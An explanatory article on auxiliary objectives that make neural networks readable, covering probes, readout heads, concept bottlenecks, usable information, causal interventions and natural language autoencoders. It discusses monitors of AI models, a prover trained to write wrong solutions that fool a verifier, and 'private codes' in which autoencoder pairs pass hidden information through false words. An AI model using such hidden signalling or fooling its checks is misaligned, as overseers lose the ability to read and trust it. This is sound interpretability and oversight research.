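# What training a neural network to be readable does to its internal representations

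## What does it mean to train a network to be readable?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to produce the right outputs. Ordinary training scores only those outputs, so it usually results in a program that performs well but whose inner workings nobody can follow. Some researchers therefore add a second goal, which is to make the network readable: people or simple tools should be able to tell what information it holds partway through its computation, or to check the explanation it writes. A loss term or constraint that encourages this is an auxiliary decodability objective.

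Much of the demand for readable networks comes from people who oversee AI systems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They argue that safety methods based on behaviour alone can miss a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Overseers already read the inside of models where they can. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built small classifiers that read the internal numbers of Google's Gemini model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed monitors now running in the public product. Gemini computes those numbers anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation, but the classifiers are less accurate on inputs unlike their training examples, such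 as much longer prompts. Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning but warn that it gives an incomplete view, and that new designs which reason in hidden numbers instead of words could remove that view. All these monitors depend on what ordinary training happens to leave legible. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that training for legibility would reduce this reliance on luck.

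### Layers, loss and gradient

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes covering features such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a species, such as "crow", but the user can't tell whether anything inside it detected black wings.

The photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, sums the products in many different combinations, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list of numbers. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on. The list a layer produces for a given photograph is its representation of that photograph, or hidden state, usually written h. The last layer turns its list into 200 probabilities, one per species. Language models work similarly, but their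 input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own hidden state, and each layer adds its result to that state instead of replacing it.

Looking at h directly seldom helps, because a single number in it often responds to several unrelated things, such as black wings and open water, and one idea may be spread over hundreds of numbers. So any reader of h has to weigh many numbers together.

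Training uses a measure of the network's error, called the loss. For a classifier, this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. If the network is shown a crow and gives "crow" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. These values use the natural logarithm, so their unit is the nat, which researchers also use to state how much worse a language model predicts text after a change to its training. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The gradient is calculated backwards from the output through the layers, so an error in the species name can change weights in the first layer. If a loss is measured elsewhere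 in the network, its gradient is also calculated backwards from that point, unless someone blocks it.

### Probes and readout heads

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether wing colour can be read from some layer of a finished classifier. The simplest approach is to leave the network alone, run the photographs through it, save h for each one, and fit a small classifier that predicts wing colour from h. That classifier is a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the linear version:

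probe(h) = softmax(W h + b)

W has one row of weights and b has one offset for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because probes measure the network without changing it.

Alain and Bengio put probes on ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, and used each probe to predict the object in the picture. The error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. Yet no layer can add information about the picture. By the data processing inequality, if X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. The layers instead put the information into a form that a simple probe can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion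 beside a printout of raw computer code for the same lion. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

So a probe measures how easily a specified reader can recover a fact. Whether the fact is present at all and whether the output depends on it are separate questions.

A readout head can have exactly the same form as a probe, but researchers train the head together with the network, so the head's errors change the network's weights as well as its own. Heads of this kind were in use before researchers took an interest in oversight. Inception v3, another image classifier that Alain and Bengio examined, has an extra classifier partway up that helps with training and that engineers can discard afterwards. That head predicts the same object classes as the main output, whereas a head trained for readability predicts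 something that a person wants to look up. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, attached such heads to language models so that chosen words from the preceding text would stay readable in the hidden state. A head and a network that learn together can adapt to each other in ways that no outside reader shares, so Dingeto never counts the head's own accuracy as evidence and reports only the scores of new probes fitted after training.

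### The general form of the objective

Most of the methods fit one line:

total loss = task loss + w × readability loss

For the bird classifier, the task loss measures errors in the species name, and the readability loss measures errors in the wing colour that a reader recovers. The researcher fixes the readability loss's weight, w, at zero or larger before training. At w = 0, the formula describes ordinary training. If the two goals compete, then as w rises, a given fall in wing-colour errors can outweigh a larger rise in species errors. Madsen and colleagues use the same formula with several readability losses, each with its own weight.

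The value of w means little by itself, because its effect depends on how the researcher adds up the losses. In the version that Koh and colleagues trained jointly, w was 0.01 for the birds and 1 for a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays. Their formula adds a separate loss for every attribute, so the combined weight was about 1.1 for the 112 bird attributes and 10 for the ten x-ray attributes, roughly a ninefold difference.

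### Four places to impose readability

Where the second term acts matters more than its size.

Training for readability can act on a side head, a separate output branch that reads one of the network's layers. In a network that identifies birds, for example, one branch may predict the species and another the wing colour. Koh and colleagues point out that overwriting the predicted wing colour in such a network doesn't change the predicted species, because no connection runs from one to the other. The wing-colour head can affect the species prediction only through training, by changing the layers that both branches share.

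A bottleneck closes that gap. Koh and colleagues shrank one layer to 112 units, trained each unit to match one attribute, and computed the species from those units alone. Changing "black wings" to "red wings" therefore changes the numbers the network uses to predict the species. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use this property to distinguish built-in interpretability from explanation after the fact. The readable parts must lie on the path to the output, so that altering them directly alters the result. A side head does not meet this requirement, however accurate it is. Researchers have since built bottlenecks into language models. Steerling-8B, trained by Madsen and colleagues, rebuilds its last hidden state as a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder before it predicts any text. The last two parts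 are included because no list of named concepts covers everything a language model needs, but information can also pass through them without being labelled.

The third place is the weights or hidden states themselves, where nobody has to supply a list of attributes. A sparsity penalty favours networks with few active connections, a modularity penalty favours connections that fall into separate groups, and a reconstruction loss pulls a hidden state towards a version that some reader can rebuild from a description or code. Researchers hope such structure will be easier to follow, whatever it represents. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) used a strict constraint instead of a penalty. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each part of a small language model were set to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in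 the sparsest models. This constraint has no w, so the share of nonzero weights controls the trade-off instead. With model size held fixed, a smaller share gave simpler internal mechanisms but worse predictions.

Finally, the term can act on the explanation that a model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large language model write solutions to school mathematics problems while a much smaller model estimated whether each solution was correct. The large model's reward combined the solution's correctness with the small model's estimate. To make the small model harder to fool, they also trained the large one to write wrong solutions that would pass, and trained the small one to catch them. Gradients cannot pass backwards through the model's choice of each word, so they used reinforcement learning, which samples solutions,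 scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Legibility in this sense concerns whether a reader can check the solution, not how the model arrived at it. Training can make solutions easier to check without changing how the model finds them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train one model to solve the problems, then freeze its weights and train a second model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form.

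### The stop-gradient switch

A readout head and a probe can share the same formula, layer and labels, but the probe's code has one extra instruction, a stop-gradient. It passes h forward to the reader unchanged but sends no gradient back. The reader's errors therefore adjust only the reader, and w affects only how the reader trains. Alain and Bengio draw the stop-gradient as a diode, the electrical part that lets current through in one direction.

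The effect appears even in a network whose layer holds a single number. Let x measure how dark the wing pixels are, and let the layer store h = a × x, where a is a weight of the network. The head predicts "black wings" as v × h, where v is the head's own weight. Take a bird with black wings, for which x = 1 and the right answer is 1, and start from a = 0.1 and v = 1, so the prediction is 0.1. With squared error as the loss and w = 1, the gradient is −0.18 for v and −1.8 for a. A training step of size 0.1 moves v to 1.018 and a to 0.28. Most of the improvement comes from the change in a, which makes the layer store wing darkness almost three times as strongly. With the stop-gradient on, the network's weight a stays at 0.1, and repeated steps move v towards 10, where the prediction is right.

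Now start from a = 0, a layer that has dropped wing darkness altogether. The gradient for v is zero, and a head behind a stop-gradient will never learn anything, because there is nothing to read. Without the stop-gradient, the gradient for a is −2 and the first step moves a to 0.2. The layer now carries information that it did not carry before, and it does so only because someone asked to read it. (In a real network the task loss pulls on a at the same time, and may pull the other way.)

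A single model can mix the two settings. Of Steerling-8B's three readability losses, the one that matches concepts to their labels updates the whole network. Madsen and colleagues restrict the other two to the part that handles unlabelled concepts.

### Exposed or changed, and does it transfer?

Training a network to be readable may expose information that the network would have held anyway, or it may change what the network computes. The bird experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which happened. Linear probes on Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the jointly trained bottleneck got 3.1% wrong, so training clearly made the attributes easier to read. But Koh and colleagues had assigned attributes by species, so every crow counts as black-winged if most crows in the data are. The correct species therefore determines all 112 attributes, and the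 ordinary classifier named it for about 82% of the photographs. For those birds, at least, the bottleneck may only have made existing information easier to read, or it may identify the species in a different way, and the error rates are consistent with both explanations.

An overseer also needs to know whether findings from such networks hold for models trained without the extra goal, as most models in use are. Weight-sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that Gao, Rajaram and their colleagues at OpenAI think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. A mechanism found in a weight-sparse model is therefore useful for overseeing those systems only if something like it also exists in ordinary networks. So far the group has only preliminary results on this, from trained "bridges" that translate between the hidden states of weight-sparse and ordinary models.

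## How can one tell whether training exposed information or changed the computation?

To tell whether bottleneck training exposed Koh and colleagues' bird attributes or changed how the network names species, one has to distinguish whether a fact is present, decodable, or used. A fact is present in a representation if the representation determines it, decodable if a specified simple method, such as a linear probe, can recover it, and used if the output depends on it. A fact can be present but not decodable, or decodable but not used. The output can also depend on a fact that no linear probe recovers, because the network's later layers are not linear.

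### Present and decodable

Mutual information measures how much of a fact is present. Let Y be the fact and H(Y) its entropy, which is the lowest average loss anyone can reach by guessing Y blind. Let H(Y | h) be the lowest average loss for someone who sees the hidden state h. Then

I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

For a fair coin flip, the entropy H(Y) is 0.69 nats, or one bit. If h determines the outcome, H(Y | h) is zero and h contains the full bit of information about Y.

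In this notation, the data processing inequality is I(h₂; Y) ≤ I(h₁; Y) for every fact Y about the input, provided that layer 2 receives its input only from layer 1. Training can stop layer 2 from discarding wing colour, or make wing colour easier to read out, but it cannot make layer 2 recover information that layer 1 has lost. In a language model, the inequality holds for the hidden states of all tokens taken together. A single token's state can gain information in later layers because attention copies information into it from the states of other tokens.

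Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor guide to readability. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. By this measure the messages contain the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reader with a family V of permitted readers, for instance all linear probes. H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can reach with h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it:

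I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

This is V-information, or usable information. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible reader. If V is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message creates it, and a layer of a network can too. A linear probe's average loss on new examples estimates H_V(Y | h) for linear readers, so probing experiments come close to measuring usable information. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of such estimates, and the bound shrinks as the sample grows if V is not too complex.

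In language models, knowing that a hidden state contains some information tells us almost nothing about whether training exposed that information or changed the computation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and any finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. Exceptions require either deliberate choices, such as giving two words identical input vectors, or coarse rounding of the numbers. The last token's state therefore determines the whole prompt and every fact that follows from it, including the answer to any sum in the prompt.

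Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It needs the states at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

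### Two fair bits

Suppose a layer has two units, x1 and x2, each independently 0 or 1 with equal chance. Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The layer determines the exclusive-or completely, so the mutual information between the two is one bit.

A linear threshold reader computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and answers 1 when the result is positive. To get all four cases right it needs:

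- b ≤ 0, for the case (0, 0)
- w1 + b > 0, for (1, 0)
- w2 + b > 0, for (0, 1)
- w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, for (1, 1)

Adding the two middle lines gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and adding the outer two gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear threshold gets more than three cases right, and answering 1 whenever either bit is 1 gets three. A linear probe that outputs probabilities minimizes its loss by giving 0.5 every time. That loss is 0.69 nats, the same as guessing without seeing the layer, so the probe's usable information is zero, even though a threshold can reach 75% accuracy on the same layer.

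If a linear readout head is attached and trained to predict the exclusive-or, its loss stays at 0.69 until the layer changes. Adding one unit to the layer is enough, u = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The head can then compute x1 + x2 − 2u, which equals the exclusive-or in all four cases. The new unit raises usable information from zero to one bit and leaves mutual information unchanged.

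The network now does a calculation that it did not do before. Whether this affects its behaviour depends on the main task. If the task is to report x1, the weights from u to the output can stay at zero, and deleting u would ruin the head's predictions without changing the output. Readout heads can leave such unused content in language models too. If the task needed the exclusive-or, an ordinary network would have to build something like u anyway, and the head might only make it do so in an earlier layer.

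### A rotation

One can also change how readable a network looks without changing what it does. Suppose that one unit, a, responds to black wings and another, b, to hooked beaks, and that the next layer applies linear weights to both. Replacing them with p = (a − b)/√2 and q = (a + b)/√2 rotates the pair by 45 degrees, so each unit now responds to both features. But a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (q − p)/√2, so new weights in the next layer can undo the rotation exactly and keep every later value in the network the same.

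The general rule takes one line. Insert any invertible matrix M, so that h becomes Mh, and change the next reading weights from W to WM⁻¹. Then WM⁻¹Mh = Wh. The same change to a linear probe's weights keeps its predictions the same, so linear decodability survives. Someone who inspects single units, however, will find the second network much harder to follow. (If M stretches some directions far more than others, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights may score differently. A pure rotation avoids this.)

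*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos and colleagues, 2024) showed that the hidden states of real transformers can also be rotated without changing the output. The rotation is applied to the main stream of hidden states, to which each block adds its results. It must be applied everywhere the network writes to the stream or reads from it, from the first word vectors to the final output layer. The output then stays the same because the usual normalisation step, RMSNorm, rescales a state without favouring any direction. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average, which singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal. SliceGPT handles this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

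Non-linear units allow fewer reversible changes than linear ones. Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, worked out which changes can be undone after they pass through layers of rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs. For the hidden layers Mohan studied, these changes are reorderings of the units and positive rescalings. Mixing two units, as in the wing-and-beak example, can generally be undone only if that part of the network is linear.

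### Comparing a trained model with its control

The basic test is to compare the network with a matched control, a model trained on the same data with the same settings but without the auxiliary objective. The control is needed because ordinary training might have made the network just as readable. Fitting a new probe to each model shows how much the objective changed what that kind of probe can decode.

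High probe accuracy can have other causes, though. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for parts of speech may detect word frequency, which correlates with them, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue that accuracy also depends on the probe's own ability to learn the task. To measure that ability, they gave every distinct word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and trained the probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at part-of-speech tagging, but more selective.

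The control has to account for the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

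Random labels can also mislead. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which reads a language model through prompts, scored 74% on random word labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. It would be the worst method in the comparison if judged by selectivity, the gap between those two scores, yet the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation can help with a random label, contrary to the assumption behind selectivity, because a state that identifies the word helps a reader look up any label attached to that word.

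Similarity measures compare two networks' representations of the same inputs, and nobody has to choose a fact to test for in advance. Procrustes analysis looks for a rotation that aligns one set of hidden states with the other, while linear regression allows any linear map. Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's late layers through a small trained connector and measures accuracy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) showed that each result depends on the family of readers used, and that a more flexible family never makes two representations look less alike. Two common measures, CKA and RSA, closely tracked the score for rotation plus uniform rescaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). Both would treat the rotated bird network as identical to the original.

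Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Layers that matched almost perfectly were almost certain to support the task equally well, but many pairs that matched poorly did too, so low similarity does not prove that the function changed. Two layers can also be very similar and still differ in a way that matters. In the two-bit example, a linear map from the old layer (x1, x2) reconstructs 91% of the variance of the new layer (x1, x2, u), but a linear reader needs the missing 9% to recover the exclusive-or.

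### Changing the network to see what it uses

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the information, which requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises a well-known version from 2021, in which Elazar and colleagues found the directions from which a linear probe reads a feature, removed them, and measured how much the model's performance fell. The edit replaces the representation h with h − Ph, where Ph is the part of h that lies along those directions. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for the damage that any such edit does.

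Features that align closely with a probe can have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the hidden state into many simpler features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how much they affected the output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that appeared in both rankings flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that appeared only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features.

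Probes may not locate the relevant layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy for a vision-language distinction at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, but intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5.

Interventions have their own weaknesses. An edited state may be unlike any that occurred in training, so a fall in accuracy can come from the disturbance rather than the loss of the fact. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may hold another copy of the fact elsewhere.

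Researchers can also switch the objective off partway through training and let the main task continue. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) did this with a model that generates hidden vectors before answering a question about an image. An auxiliary loss trained those vectors to match the relevant part of the image. When they dropped the loss for the last 1,000 of 2,500 steps, the cosine similarity fell from 0.555 to 0.464 (1 is a perfect match), while accuracy on a visual search test went from 70.2% to 69.6%. Accuracy therefore depended little on the extra loss late in training. However, the weights may still carry the loss's effect from the first 1,500 steps, and a feature may survive such a test only because nothing in the remaining training removes it. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the vectors directly to test whether the answer depends on them.

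### Brackets and repeated names

Two studies from 2026 combined probes with interventions in small models whose tasks are simple enough to check.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. Two other quantities describe the nesting: depth, the number of open brackets, and distance, which measures how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. Predictions from probes on the last layer's output correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and only 0.35 for distance. The open bracket was easy to find in the attention pattern, because each closing bracket in the second layer directed about 98% or more of its attention to the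 matching opening bracket.

The team then measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy, even on harder versions of the task with more bracket types or deeper nesting. Removing the two main distance directions did not lower it either, although removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points. On the harder versions, blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

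When Sharma and colleagues removed the depth and distance probes' directions from the vectors that the second layer uses to calculate attention, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. These directions evidently help the network find the bracket, even though removing them from the last layer's output, which the probes read, made little difference. That may be because the network has already calculated attention by that point. A finding of "not used" therefore applies only to the place and the kind of edit that the researchers tried.

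One extra training run, identical except for its random seed, reached similar accuracy but found the matching bracket in its first layer. A researcher who compares one model with one control could mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the objective, so both the model and the control need several runs.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. But early in training, the Pythia language models tend to give the repeated name a higher probability. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model picked the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time.

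An obvious suspect is the information that a name has already occurred. A linear reader could recover it from the hidden state at the second "John", and Dahiya and Blondin subtracted increasing amounts of the direction it used. If this direction caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell to 29.0% with one unit removed and 23.0% with four. Random directions, and one fitted to shuffled labels, left accuracy roughly unchanged. The output did depend on the decoded direction, then, but the direction was not what made the model choose the wrong name. (They fitted it to the same 300 prompts that they tested it on, so its readability on new prompts is uncertain.)

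The state at that position did matter, because replacing it across several layers with random numbers of the same overall size turned the average preference towards the right name. Dahiya and Blondin traced much of the error to 21 of the model's 144 attention heads (the parallel units in attention layers, unrelated to readout heads), which they chose using separate prompts. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the right name's score (its logit) by 0.80 relative to the repeated name's. In a further comparison, the chosen heads gave a gain of 1.09, while none of 200 sets of similar heads gave more than 0.06.

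### Which inputs a head keeps apart

For joint-embedding predictive architectures, a theorem specifies what an auxiliary head forces the network to preserve. In these models, an encoder E turns an observation o, such as an image, into a representation. A second network, T, uses that representation and an action a to predict the representation of the next observation. The loss compares only representations, so the encoder can reach zero loss by mapping every observation to the same point. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a head P that must predict a chosen function of the observation, p(o), such as a reward.

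The theorem assumes that the next observation, f(o, a), depends only on the current one and the action. It also assumes that training drives both losses exactly to zero:

T(E(o), a) = E(f(o, a)) and P(E(o)) = p(o), for every o and a

Under these conditions, two observations must have different representations if p differs between them or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

To see why, suppose two observations share a representation. P then gives the same output for both, so p must be the same for both. T also gives the same output for both after any given action, so the next observations share a representation too. The same argument applies to those observations and to all later ones. Two observations with the same representation therefore can't lead to different values of p under the same actions. A version for finite data gives the same guarantee for pairs that the recorded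 transitions already distinguish.

Yu and colleagues tested this with images of zero to eight objects, where each action adds or removes objects. The function p was 1 for exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. Adding or removing objects eventually gives different values of p for any two images with different counts, so the theorem requires at least nine groups of images. Training with both losses produced nine clusters. The head's loss alone produced roughly three coarse clusters, and the prediction loss alone produced one. When they replaced p with a random function of the whole image, the clusters no longer followed the count. A separate decoder could then recover the objects' positions and some of their colour and shape, which it could not do before.

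The guarantee covers only whether inputs stay distinct. It does not force equivalent images together, and the clusters sometimes spread out during training (the published plots show them at their most compact). It also does not ensure that a newly trained linear probe can read the count, or that anything else in the network uses it. In language models, different prompts already have different states, so the guarantee would add little, and decodability matters more.

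### Re-expressed, added, reorganised

An auxiliary objective can affect a network in three ways, sometimes all at once.

Training re-expresses information when it puts information the network would have contained anyway into a form that is easier to read. The rotation is the purest case because it changes nothing else. The exclusive-or head also re-expresses information, although the network has to compute a new unit to do it. Typically, the evidence is that a linear probe does better on the trained model than on its matched control, while a more flexible probe does equally well on both.

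Training adds information if the network would otherwise have lost it. For example, a layer might drop wing darkness altogether and store it only once a readout head is trained to report it. In that case, even flexible readers should fail to recover it from the control. Their failure wouldn't fully prove that the information is missing, since they would also fail to read an encrypted message. In a language model, nearly everything about the prompt is technically present, so "added" is meaningful only relative to a stated reader and numerical precision.

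Training has changed the computation if the network now reaches its output by different steps. Probes alone cannot detect this. Researchers have to make the same intervention in the network trained to be readable and in matched controls, then compare the results. For example, if removing wing colour changes the predicted species in the bottleneck network but not in several matched controls, the objective has changed how the network identifies birds.

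## Do reconstruction losses preserve information inside a network or remove it?

A reconstruction loss can increase the information a network retains, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on what has to be reconstructed and whether the gradient reaches the network under study. If that network is frozen, only the reader learns, and the network holds the same information as before. If the network has to keep enough information to reconstruct its input, it usually retains more. If training moves its hidden states towards a reader's imperfect reconstructions of them, the network tends to lose whatever information the reconstructions lack.

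### Turning a frozen model's hidden states into text

An autoencoder compresses an input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the input is a hidden state and the compressed version is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such systems for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each system consists of two additional copies of the model under study, and the original model's weights stay frozen.

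One copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt that contains a placeholder token. The hidden state h replaces that token's input vector, and the verbaliser writes a description of h. The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It receives only the description, and a linear map with an offset turns its final hidden state into an estimate, ĥ. The loss is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

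The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser outputs words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖² for each description.

This objective doesn't require readable English. When the team started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average state and 1 for a perfect one. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

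Some of what the descriptions mention does affect the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state. When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked only about half the time.

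The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model had just read, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations.

### Auditing the descriptions claim by claim

Dingeto investigated how a description full of errors can lead to a good reconstruction, using a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto scored the reconstructions on a scale where 0 means that a rebuilt state resembles the original no more than it resembles an unrelated state, and 1 is a perfect match. The reconstructions averaged 0.84. A separate language model then changed one claim at a time in the descriptions, for instance by replacing one name with another, and Dingeto counted the claim as grounded if the score fell by more than a set threshold. Of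 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The result depends heavily on the editing model changing only the intended claim. One model that Dingeto tried did this in 68% of cases. Most of its other edits also rewrote surrounding text, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. The model used for the published figures changed only the intended claim 99% of the time.

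The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by score. A topic known to be encoded in the hidden state ranked first only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be around 7.5%, though the rate for topics may not apply to names and numbers. Many of the specifics may also be missing from the hidden state, or at least not readable by a linear probe. After correction for chance, probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general topic with about 18%.

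What the descriptions mostly pass on is the gist. Paraphrasing them kept 89% of the score, while masking the content words left only 4%.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separated these two abilities in a different test of a released autoencoder, using the reconstructor as a judge and treating the verbaliser's own description as the true one. That description matched the hidden state better than descriptions from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a fluent alternative that differed in one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify a hidden state,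 and that a text can be sufficient while describing the state wrongly.

More training on the same loss doesn't reliably help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked scores on several tests while training autoencoders for the model Qwen3-8B. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for telling when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction more may have crowded out this information.

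A direct reward for accuracy worked better. For 50 extra rounds, a language model judged the claims, rewarding verifiably true ones and penalising false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. Using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague instead. When Dingeto rewarded groundedness, the reward score rose but the audit found no more grounded claims, because the verbaliser had mainly learned to restructure its sentences.

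Despite their errors, the descriptions can make information easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the original text. The verbaliser had re-expressed information already in the model.

### Private codes

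A reconstruction can also depend on false claims. To find such cases, Dingeto trained small transformers on synthetic stories built from templates, so that the true content of every hidden state was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser's description placed her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing the correct name lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing "market" lowered it by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11.

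The verbaliser and reconstructor had evidently come to use wrong words as signals for something in the hidden state. Dingeto calls these private codes, and they appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor that had never been given the pair's output could not use them. When it replaced the original reconstructor, the share of claims that counted as grounded in the parts of the stories that carried codes fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded.

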